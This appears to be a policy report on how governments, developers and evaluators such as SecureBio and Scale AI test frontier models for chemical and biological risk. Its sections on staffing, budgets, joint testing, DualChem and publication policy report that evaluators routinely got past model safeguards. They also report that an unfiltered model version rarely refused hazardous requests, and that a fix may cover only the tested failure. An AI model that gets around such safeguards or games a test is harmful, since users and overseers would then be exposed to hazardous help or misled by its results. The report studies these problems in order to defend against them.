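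Public money should probably go first to trials with novices, because there are enough novices to fill them and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern people with only basic training. The higher thresholds will be harder to calibrate, because an agency would struggle to recruit hundreds of trained virologists for two months and might not want to give them practice in the skills it worries about. Evaluators will have to rely more there on small expert exercises and on what companies learn from their users.

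## The expertise the work requires and where it is found

Few organizations employ everyone needed to design a biosecurity evaluation, run it and interpret the results. The work requires laboratory science, chemistry, threat assessment, AI engineering, statistics, and knowledge of security and law. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that developers may lack specialists in chemical and biological weapons. Government agencies employ many such specialists but have trouble recruiting AI engineers.

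### What goes wrong when a skill is missing

People with laboratory experience can often tell whether a model's instructions would work in practice. Models write fluently about procedures they get wrong, as they did on one task in the Active Site trial. A grader who knows the subject only from textbooks might give such an answer full marks, or mark down an unusual method that a practitioner would recognize as sound.

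Chemistry evaluations need their own specialists. A virologist has no special ability to judge an answer about chemical synthesis, and may be used to thinking about harms that spread from person to person, unlike those from chemicals. A team of biologists could run a chemistry benchmark, but they would be poor at spotting bad questions or deciding whether a high score mattered.

Intelligence and law enforcement analysts do most threat assessment, studying which people might want to cause harm and what they can do. Without these analysts, evaluators may test for the attacker they find easiest to imagine. Anthropic, for example, designed its filters with novices in mind, and the filters did little to hinder some of the scientists using its models. Even good analysts have little evidence for estimating the risk, since there have been few chemical or biological attacks.

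AI engineering matters because a model's score depends heavily on how evaluators set it up, and a team without engineering skills will usually underestimate the model. Evaluators choose which software tools the model can use, how long it can work on a problem and how many attempts it gets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that finding the setup that brings out a model's full ability takes experimentation. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was flawed.

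A trial with too few people can hide a model's ability, and a badly chosen comparison can exaggerate it. A developer's claim that its model outperforms human experts means very little if the experts were unpaid volunteers who rushed through the questions without their usual reference works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends giving experts suitable incentives and the tools they would normally use, and generally keeping graders from knowing whose answers they are grading.

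Security specialists help decide who can see the questions and results, some of which may be information hazards. Laboratory studies require legal knowledge because they have to comply with safety regulations and international treaties. Testing a model can also require it, because most AI companies forbid users to try to break their safeguards. According to NIST, the US testing center's agreements with developers waive these terms of service so that its staff can look for weaknesses.

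### People trained in both fields, or mixed teams

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Hopkins argues that for biosecurity evaluations, agencies should look for AI experts who also know biology, or biologists who also know AI, instead of generalists. She adds that there aren't enough such people and that the government should help train more. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had recommended investing in education that combines the two fields, but the plan's workforce section focused on the electricians and other technicians needed to build AI infrastructure.

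Her argument is strongest for problems that fall between the two fields. A model may fail a biology question because it lacks the knowledge, because it used a software tool incorrectly, or because the scoring program rejected a correct answer. A biologist could miss the software error, and an engineer could fail to recognize that the rejected answer was correct. Someone trained in both fields is more likely to notice either problem.

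Nobody is an expert in all of virology, chemistry, statistics, machine learning and intelligence analysis, so any serious testing program needs a team. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a team that combines virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy and tripled in size during 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers a panel of experts most valuable when it combines scientific and technical knowledge with experience in biosecurity or national security.

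A mixed team can still reach bad conclusions if its most senior member dominates the discussion. The institute suggests structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It also advises evaluators to record where the experts disagreed. Officials might otherwise mistake an average of two opposing views for a consensus.

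A small agency can combine the two approaches fairly well by hiring a few people trained in both AI and biology to coordinate specialists borrowed from other organizations. If it hired only specialists, it would have no one to integrate their work, and many jobs would probably go unfilled if it required dual training for all of them.

### Where the specialists work

The leading AI companies have the most AI engineers. They also employ some biologists and pay outsiders for help. SecureBio, for example, has measured how well human experts do on test questions, checked the quality of evaluations and assessed models before release. It licenses its tests to several of the leading developers.

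SecureBio also has a biology research contract with the US testing center and takes part in a contract to provide biosecurity evaluations for the European Union's AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise efficiently, but a company, the US government and the EU could all be relying on the same few people. In that case, agreement between their tests would be weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests.

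UK AISI combines several kinds of expertise. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. By its own count, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

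CAISI's main inherited strength is measurement, the traditional work of NIST. It can also draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. Lawmakers wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the center received $10 million. For other expertise, CAISI has agreements with outside organizations, including SecureBio, the RAND research institute, the evaluator METR and Carnegie Mellon University. Some of these agreements give it access to private benchmarks.

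CAISI may not need a large staff of biologists and chemists. IFP expects the center to develop tests in those fields with agencies that already have the expertise, such as the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy. AI researchers are harder to find at other agencies, because most of the best ones work for the companies whose models the center tests. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit them faster.

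Defense and intelligence agencies have most of the knowledge of real threats, while health agencies know more about how diseases spread and how to treat them. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have the scientists, buildings and computers needed to work with classified information. CAISI's problem is therefore largely getting people from these places to work on the same test.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce combines federal expertise

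CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce is the main arrangement for bringing together expertise from across government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. The founding members included ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but the only health agency was the National Institutes of Health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which investigates outbreaks, was not a founding member. By May 2026, the task force had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies.

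Members of the task force contribute specialists, equipment and other resources. Together they develop new evaluation methods, assess risks to national security and carry out red-teaming exercises. The task force also covers fields outside biology, including nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, so members have only part of their time for biosecurity.

The task force also gives experts with security clearances a way to help private developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, evaluators from across government can take part in tests of companies' models and regularly provide feedback through the task force. An expert could, for instance, test a model against a secret threat profile and tell the developer which kinds of answer were worrying, without revealing why. The developer would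 have to accept some of this advice on trust.

### The nuclear partnership as a comparison

The most detailed public account of such an exchange concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal sensitive information. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret setting.

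Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, reports that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

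Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless, whereas almost all real conversations are. A false-alarm rate too low to show up among a few hundred prompts could therefore still produce more false alarms than genuine cases in ordinary use. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged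 some conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

The same method could work in biology, but it would be harder to organize. Knowledge of nuclear weapons design is concentrated in a few government laboratories, so one agency could supply most of what Anthropic needed. Biological knowledge is spread across universities, hospitals and drug companies, and much of it is public. Far more people also have good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses than about nuclear weapons design, which makes a list of warning signs harder to write. No US agency is as central to biology as the NNSA is to nuclear weapons, so the TRAINS Taskforce would have to assemble the list from several agencies.

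Close cooperation also carries security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that partnerships between the laboratories and AI companies can spread sensitive data across more organizations, some with weaker security than others. The nuclear project seems to have limited this risk, because the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs but withheld the secret information the list was based on. A project that required company engineers to work with the secret information would be riskier.

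Security rules can also keep out the AI experts that government needs. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Britain's slow and restrictive clearance process can prevent specialists who haven't lived in the country for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AI research is international, so this probably excludes many good candidates. An agency can avoid some of the problem by designing tests in unclassified settings and leaving only the parts that involve secrets to cleared staff.

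### CAISSI's budget

IFP estimates that the full cost of a technical employee is around $350,000 a year, including a salary of about $195,000. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power, laboratory trials or contractors. Besides biosecurity, those people would have to cover cybersecurity, foreign AI models and the center's other work.

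Many officials agree that the center needs more money. In January 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that it could benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure.

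| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress provided for 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for basic tests and standards |
| $27 million | The White House's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the AI Action Plan asks of the center |
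| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

Obernolte's bill would only authorize spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately. IFP's higher estimate is close to the British budget, but this doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because IFP based its calculations partly on UK AISI's staffing.

Besides the limits of funding, Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could employ, and he withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. The center may need to pay its leading researchers more than the normal federal maximum, which requires special hiring authority. Even then, they will earn far less than they could at an AI company.

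### CAISSI's changes of leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still starting the job, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

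His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early November, Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June 30, was still the center's acting director. ABC News reported that officials had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

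Technical staff can keep running existing tests without a permanent director. Starting a long project is harder, because someone has to commit money to it and persuade other agencies to lend their experts. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first session to publication, more than twice as long as Fall was in charge. An acting director could approve such a trial, but might prefer to leave the decision to a successor.

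If the Post's account is correct, Burns lost the job because of the kind of experience the center has most trouble recruiting. Officials can reasonably worry about conflicts of interest when someone regulates or tests a former employer's products. But Britain dealt with at least the financial part of this problem without turning the person away. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. Selling shares doesn't remove loyalty to former colleagues, but an agency can also keep a new employee out of decisions about a previous employer for a year or two.

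### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is also creating a separate organization that combines AI and biology. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced it on October 24, with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's stated mission is to defend against outbreaks, and it will initially use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. UK AISI remains responsible for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

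The companies' commitments are mostly in kind. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These contributions will help research, but the lab can't use model credits to pay virologists or buy laboratory equipment.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which will give it closer links to health agencies than CAISSI appears to have. Its dependence on two AI companies would be a serious problem if it judged the safety of their models, but it matters less for research on vaccines.

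The lab could still affect biosecurity evaluations through the people it hires. It plans to recruit specialists in both AI and biology, so at first it may compete with UK AISI for candidates. Over several years, it could also train some of the people Hopkins wants governments to hire, who know both fields.

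## How joint testing has worked in practice

Even a good team of specialists can learn very little if a developer gives it the wrong version of a model or provides access too late. Pre-deployment access, which means access to a model for testing before its public release, covers very different arrangements. One evaluator might get a nearly finished model for three weeks with its protections removed, while another might get an early version for a few days with every refusal and filter in place.

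### What access to a model involves

The terms of access cover which version of the model the evaluator tests, when, for how long and with which safeguards removed. Developers keep adjusting a model until its release, so results from an early version may not apply to the one the public gets. A later test comes closer to the finished product but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

Evaluators need time to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities. Users will keep experimenting for months after release, so a week-long test will probably miss some of what they find.

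Removing safeguards matters most for capability tests, but it can help with safeguard tests too. Evaluators can switch off one layer of protection to see whether the others work without it.

An early dispute was over how much access UK AISI had when it tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortly before Anthropic released the model in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the access was probably shallow, since Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post infers this partly from what Anthropic left out, so it could be wrong about the British test. But it is right that users with more time and better techniques may later draw out abilities that a restricted evaluator missed.

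Four later cases show how much access can vary:

| Case | What evaluators tested | When and for how long | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US and UK tests, 2024 | Pre-release versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | Before release, for an unspecified "limited period" | o1 lacked some of the protections planned for release |
| CAISSI's agreements, as of May 2026 | Models from five developers, some still unreleased | Before and after release, for unspecified periods | Often reduced or removed |
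| DualChem, October 2026 | About 30 models | No release deadline | In place for at least some models |
| SecureBio's test, autumn 2026 | Several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra | From 22 days before release, with a final report after 18 days | Versions with all, some and none |

### The joint US and UK tests of 2024

In late 2024, US AISI (CAISI's predecessor) and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before release. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, and OpenAI released o1 on December 5. The institutes gave their findings to the developers before each release and published them a few weeks afterward.

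In these joint exercises, US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on the same model at about the same time, and helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. Both exercises covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also covered safeguards. UK AISI didn't publish its biology findings for either model, so all the public biology results come from US AISI.

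US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as reading tables in scientific papers or finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It chose practical questions because models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge. LAB-Bench also included scores from biologists with PhD-level training for comparison. The institute used five of the eight question sets, a total of 1,166 questions.

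In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the model did much worse than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when working alone, but slightly better when it could use common biology software. Claude matched the experts on tables and did significantly worse on the other three sets.

o1 matched the experts only on tables in the main comparison. But on the questions about planning genetic laboratory work, it also reached their level when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. That set had only 33 questions, so a score near 50% could easily be off by 15 percentage points because of which questions happened to be in it. The institute didn't repeat the exercise on the largest set, which had 600 questions, because of the cost.

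The multiple-choice format probably inflated the models' scores. For the o1 test, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options, and o1 scored lower on four of the five question types. Many of its wrong answers were off by only one. Someone using the model for research might not notice such an error, or might not be affected by it, so neither format measures exactly how useful the model would be.

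Technical problems took up some of the limited testing time. The version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers. Staff adjusted their setup and ran all the tests, but problems remained, so they made further changes and ran the tests again. The institutes acknowledge in their o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that a version that handled tools better might have scored higher. They also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, which is another reason the scores may be too low.

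The o1 test drew on more of the government's expertise. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both agencies belong to the TRAINS Taskforce.

The tests covered only a small part of what a biosecurity evaluation needs. They measured help with ordinary research but not knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI remained uncertain how o1's abilities translated into real risk, because it had no laboratory studies of how much the model helped people. It found that both models performed about as well as other leading models of the time, which suggests a small marginal risk only if the baseline includes those other models.

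The safeguard tests of Claude produced clearer results. Both institutes could usually get past the built-in protections they tested, as researchers had already done with other companies' models. These tests covered harmful requests in general, so they don't show how well the protections worked for biology. The institutes also noted that developers can prevent misuse in other ways.

Neither exercise had a pass mark. Both reports warn against treating the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release, and neither mentions any changes the companies made in response. The institutes benefited most, because they learned how to run such tests under time pressure and how much software tools and question formats affect the scores.

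### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

US AISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its successor signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

By that date the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is far more than the two joint tests of 2024, but the total covers all the center's subjects and may include tests of models that were already public. NIST didn't say how many evaluations dealt with biology or chemistry. The center averaged about two evaluations a month over the 20 or so months since the first agreements, and it has a small staff, so many of the evaluations were probably quite narrow.

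Developers now frequently, but not always, give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. This seems to be better access than the forum post attributed to UK AISI in June 2024. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably provide the model it was most worried about with all its safeguards in place.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, as in Anthropic's nuclear partnership. An evaluator who sends a question to a company's ordinary servers may reveal something about the threat the government has in mind, and a classified setting avoids this.

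NIST says the agreements led to voluntary product improvements, but its announcement doesn't describe any. It also doesn't specify how long evaluators get, whether they can ask for more time, or whether a developer must wait for their findings before releasing a model. The 2026 executive order on hacking abilities, by comparison, mentions a period of up to 30 days. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a typical CAISI test is closer to a thorough investigation or a quick check.

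Joint testing has also been limited in which developers and models it covers. The five developers make many of the most capable general language models, but they don't include Meta, which later signed the White House accord. Google DeepMind also makes biological AI models, including AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. NIST's announcement refers only to "frontier AI", and nothing in it suggests that the center has tested biological models.

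### DualChem, a chemistry test built with a private company

An agency can also help build a test that evaluators use repeatedly. DualChem, which Scale AI published on October 28, 2026, is the best public example. Scale is a private company that builds tests and testing software for businesses and governments.

Scale had known the government's AI center since the center's first months. Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and it chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

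Government experts helped set the scope. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover several areas of laboratory chemistry, and the wording of each could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. Older safety benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize.

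Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. That leaves more room for improvement than many biology benchmarks now do, so DualChem should be able to distinguish between new models for a while.

Sehwag reports that Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one. These participants are fairly similar to the people described in the lower thresholds of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Their assisted score was close to the average for models working alone, so they may have added little to the models' answers. That comparison holds only if they used typical models on similar questions.

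These figures do not show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, because the questions test only written answers. Nobody has published a threshold above which a DualChem score would count as dangerous, so an official who learned that a new model had scored 75% would know it was better at the test but not whether to restrict it.

The refusal results are also easy to misread. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. But the questions are ambiguous by design, and even an ideal model should answer many of them because people such as university chemists have legitimate reasons to ask.

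More worryingly, refusals had little to do with how risky a question was. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't. The models' ratings of how serious a scenario was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Developers should therefore be cautious, at least in chemistry, about relying on a model's own judgment to separate acceptable requests from dangerous ones. Filters outside the model and checks on who is using it would be more important.

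Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, even by accident. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, argues that governments need tests that models have never seen. Anyone could download the version of LAB-Bench that US AISI used, so some of its questions might have ended up in a model's training data. But outsiders can also check LAB-Bench's questions for mistakes, while with DualChem they have to rely on Scale and its reviewers.

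Scale has a commercial stake in this testing. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any area the government cares about, which would be good business for Scale. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale signed its agreement with the government. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they give CAISI good reason to have its own chemists check a sample of the questions and repeat some of the tests. Fenkell thinks the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

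The project took about 20 months from the agreement to publication. That would be far too slow for a decision about one model's release, but it is less of a problem for a benchmark, because evaluators can run the finished test on each new model. The delay is harder to justify if tests for all the other subjects each take as long, because the early tests could become too easy for the best models before the later ones are ready.

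### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A developer and a third-party evaluator can test a model without a government, as OpenAI and SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

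OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model. One had its external biology filters switched off, another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full protection planned for customers. This let SecureBio measure the model's underlying knowledge, how much of it appeared in its answers, and which layer of protection caused a refusal.

SecureBio found that an early version of the model without the outside filters rarely refused one group of hazardous requests, although versions with full protection always refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. If SecureBio had tested only the fully protected product, the filters would have hidden the problem. The weakness would have mattered if someone got past the filters, or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer whose account was later misused.

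The timing was just as important. SecureBio's first findings arrived 18 days before the release, which gave OpenAI time to change the model and SecureBio time to retest it. If SecureBio had reported only at the end, OpenAI would have had four days to respond. A government agency that needs several weeks to get its results approved could report too late for the developer to change the model and have it retested, even if the agency's tests were better.

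In the second round of testing, however, SecureBio had only a week between receiving the updated versions and submitting its report. The retest showed that OpenAI had fixed the problem on the benchmark that revealed it, but this is weaker evidence that the fix works on other kinds of request. A developer that knows which test its model failed can, perhaps unintentionally, fix the behavior only for requests like those in the test.

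SecureBio's capability results were less dramatic. The model scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, about three percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous flagship. Human experts had averaged about 22%. Scores on some other biology tests fell. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so these scores reflect the model's knowledge rather than how much help a customer would get. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model directly.

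OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests. SecureBio also compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for open and independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, which helps readers judge how much freedom SecureBio had. Still, it depended on OpenAI for the model, extra versions of it and time for testing, and no rule required OpenAI to provide any of them.

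SecureBio's summary doesn't mention any government role in the test. CAISI has its own agreement with OpenAI and may have tested the same model separately, possibly for threats that SecureBio has no way of knowing about. SecureBio's test shows that a company and an outside evaluator can find and correct a safeguard weakness in under three weeks without government help.

### What UK AISI has published since 2024

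UK AISI has published more about chemistry and biology since the joint tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It includes a virology study in which non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for a difficult procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The institute used a real laboratory to test this, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

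The ratio doesn't show how many people succeeded. A rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but they would justify very different levels of concern. The result is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI were no more likely than others to complete a set of laboratory tasks, because a person can write good instructions and then fail at the physical work. UK AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but that alone doesn't show uplift.

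The institute's most recent study in this area covers the overlap between language models and biological AI models. Some developers of biological AI models withhold details of how their tools work, partly to prevent misuse. A language model that can write and run programs might be able to rebuild such a tool from what the developers published, in which case withholding the details would offer less protection.

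UK AISI and SecureBio built ReproBAIT, a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from published papers. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced the test on October 26. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra the same day and included ReproBAIT in its assessment. The version of the model without safeguards built tools that performed between 78% and 107% as well as the published ones.

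This is stronger evidence than the 2024 tests gave that evaluators need to consider the two kinds of model together. Withholding information can still help, because a tool may depend on private data or more computing power than a typical user can afford. But a developer that keeps a biological model private while publishing a detailed paper about it should no longer assume the model will be hard to copy.

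ReproBAIT also shows how a public body can contribute to tests it doesn't run. UK AISI helped build the method, and a third-party evaluator applied it to an unreleased American model within weeks. The institute shares its own findings with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so the public probably doesn't see all of its influence on later tests.

### What each partner contributed

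Developers contributed the models, including unreleased versions and versions without safeguards, which nobody else could have provided. They also know how to get the best performance out of their own systems. An outside evaluator can report a weakness, such as a model answering too freely, but only the developer can retrain the model to correct it before release.

Governments contributed knowledge of threats and access to models from competing companies. CAISI can examine unreleased models from five developers, which are unlikely to show them to one another. It can also bring in specialists with security clearances and test in classified settings. In DualChem, the government chose chemistry, which directed a private company's effort toward a subject that had received less attention than biology. A company could have made the same choice, but with less information about which threats were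 most urgent.

Third-party evaluators contributed ready-made tests and staff who knew how to run them. SecureBio could report within four days because it had already built its benchmarks and used them on earlier models. It could also compare GPT-6.2 Astra with other companies' models on the same questions. OpenAI couldn't easily have made that comparison with a private test unless the test's owner shared it.

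Working scientists contributed material that generalists couldn't have produced. Chemists wrote and reviewed the DualChem questions, and biologists supplied the human scores needed to interpret the LAB-Bench results. OpenAI also relied on outsiders. Academics supplied the experiments for Bio-Probe, and according to Turner, a separate organization, Sequitur Research, supplied the simulated laboratory exercise.

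Some of these contributions are easier to replace than others. A government with enough money could hire its own chemists and write its own benchmarks, and a company could pay a different evaluator. But CAISI couldn't test an unreleased model that the developer refused to share, however large its budget, and SecureBio can't buy access to classified intelligence.

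## What to publish and what to keep secret

The public has seen reports on only a few of CAISI's completed evaluations. Some secrecy around biosecurity evaluations protects people from harm, but some mainly protects a company's business or an official's freedom to act. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, because the stated reason is usually just "security".

### Four reasons to withhold information

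In a biosecurity evaluation, the clearest information hazard (true information that could cause harm if spread) is a model's correct and detailed answer to a dangerous question. Evaluators can't publish such answers as evidence for their findings. Evaluators, companies and governments also withhold information for three other reasons.

| Type of information | Why someone withholds it | Who decides | When it can come out |
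|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | It could help someone cause harm | Whoever holds it, such as a scientist or a company | Possibly never |
| Classified information | Officials judge that disclosure would damage national security | The government | When officials declassify it |
| Trade secret | Competitors could use it | The company that owns it | When it loses its commercial value |
| Withheld test question | Models could learn the answer in training | The test's owner | When evaluators retire the test |

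Classified and hazardous information overlap. A detailed threat profile may be both, while the name of the agency that supplied it may be classified even though knowing it would not help anyone make a weapon. Much hazardous biology comes from universities and drug companies and so isn't classified. An evaluator therefore can't assume that unclassified information is safe to publish. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that export controls and the rules on high-risk research can restrict what evaluators communicate about their tests.

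The reason for withholding something affects how much of it needs to stay secret. A test's owner can publish old questions after replacing them, unless the questions are also hazardous. A company that leaves out the number of participants in a trial can't plausibly cite any of the four reasons.

### Arguments for secrecy and for openness

Published results could help an attacker choose a model. The BioTIER benchmark, for example, shows which models refuse the fewest hazardous prompts. But an attacker could learn much the same by trying a few chatbots, and a public ranking gives developers a reason to improve. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the exact wording of requests that got past a safeguard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also warns that someone could combine several pieces of information to cause harm. This is hard for evaluators to prevent because they rarely know what others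 are about to publish.

Publication can also spoil a test, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's questions private. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not other information about the test. Scale still published how many questions there were, who wrote them and how models scored.

The main scientific argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. It also notes that several developers already share many details privately with organizations such as national AI safety institutes. Those readers can find mistakes too, but there are few of them, and some have several clients in common. A statistician with no background in security might be the first to notice that a trial was too small to support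 its conclusion.

Openness can also help the public decide whom to trust. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike crash data, detailed biosecurity results could help someone cause harm. But a general account of how a model did on a biosecurity evaluation would carry little risk, and it would matter even to people who never use the model. A company can still mislead the public by publishing only its flattering results.

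Customers and regulators also want to compare companies. They can't do so from scores alone if one developer gave its model biology software and another didn't, or if the developers used different questions. They need developers to disclose the same details about their tests.

### Where NIST's draft guidance draws the line

In its 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers regularly publish the methods and results of their tests, in as much detail as they can without endangering the public. It also recommends that they describe their safeguards, but not in so much detail that the safeguards stop working.

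The institute is more cautious about chemical and biological risks. It suggests deciding case by case, considering how many beneficial uses a capability has compared with harmful ones, and consulting the government about sensitive findings. Its examples of information that may be useful to publish are:

- The general method for creating threat scenarios.
- Broad categories of malicious actor.
- The factors used to rank scenarios and the general approach to estimating risk.
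- How the organization finds experts and structures its panels.

It advises care in publishing detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, newly identified routes to harm and information about particular pathogens. Some of this may be suitable to share only with a limited group, which could include government agencies and third-party evaluators.

This roughly separates evaluators' methods from their conclusions. The distinction works well for a new route to harm, which is hazardous however carefully someone describes it, but less well for risk estimates. A reader could learn exactly how a company chose its panel of virologists without learning whether the panel thought the model was dangerous. The institute's caution applies to estimates for specific scenarios, so a company could and should still publish an overall judgment.

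The draft's main text also recommends sharing threat profiles with other organizations and the public so that they don't all have to do the same work. This conflicts with the caution in the appendix, although a footnote to the main text exempts classified or highly sensitive details. A company could follow both the main text and the appendix by publishing a one-sentence profile, such as "a small group with some scientific training", and restricting access to the full version.

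The institute also suggests that developers record who receives information about their risk management and what kind of information they receive. An auditor could use this record to check whether the "limited group" included anyone independent of the company.

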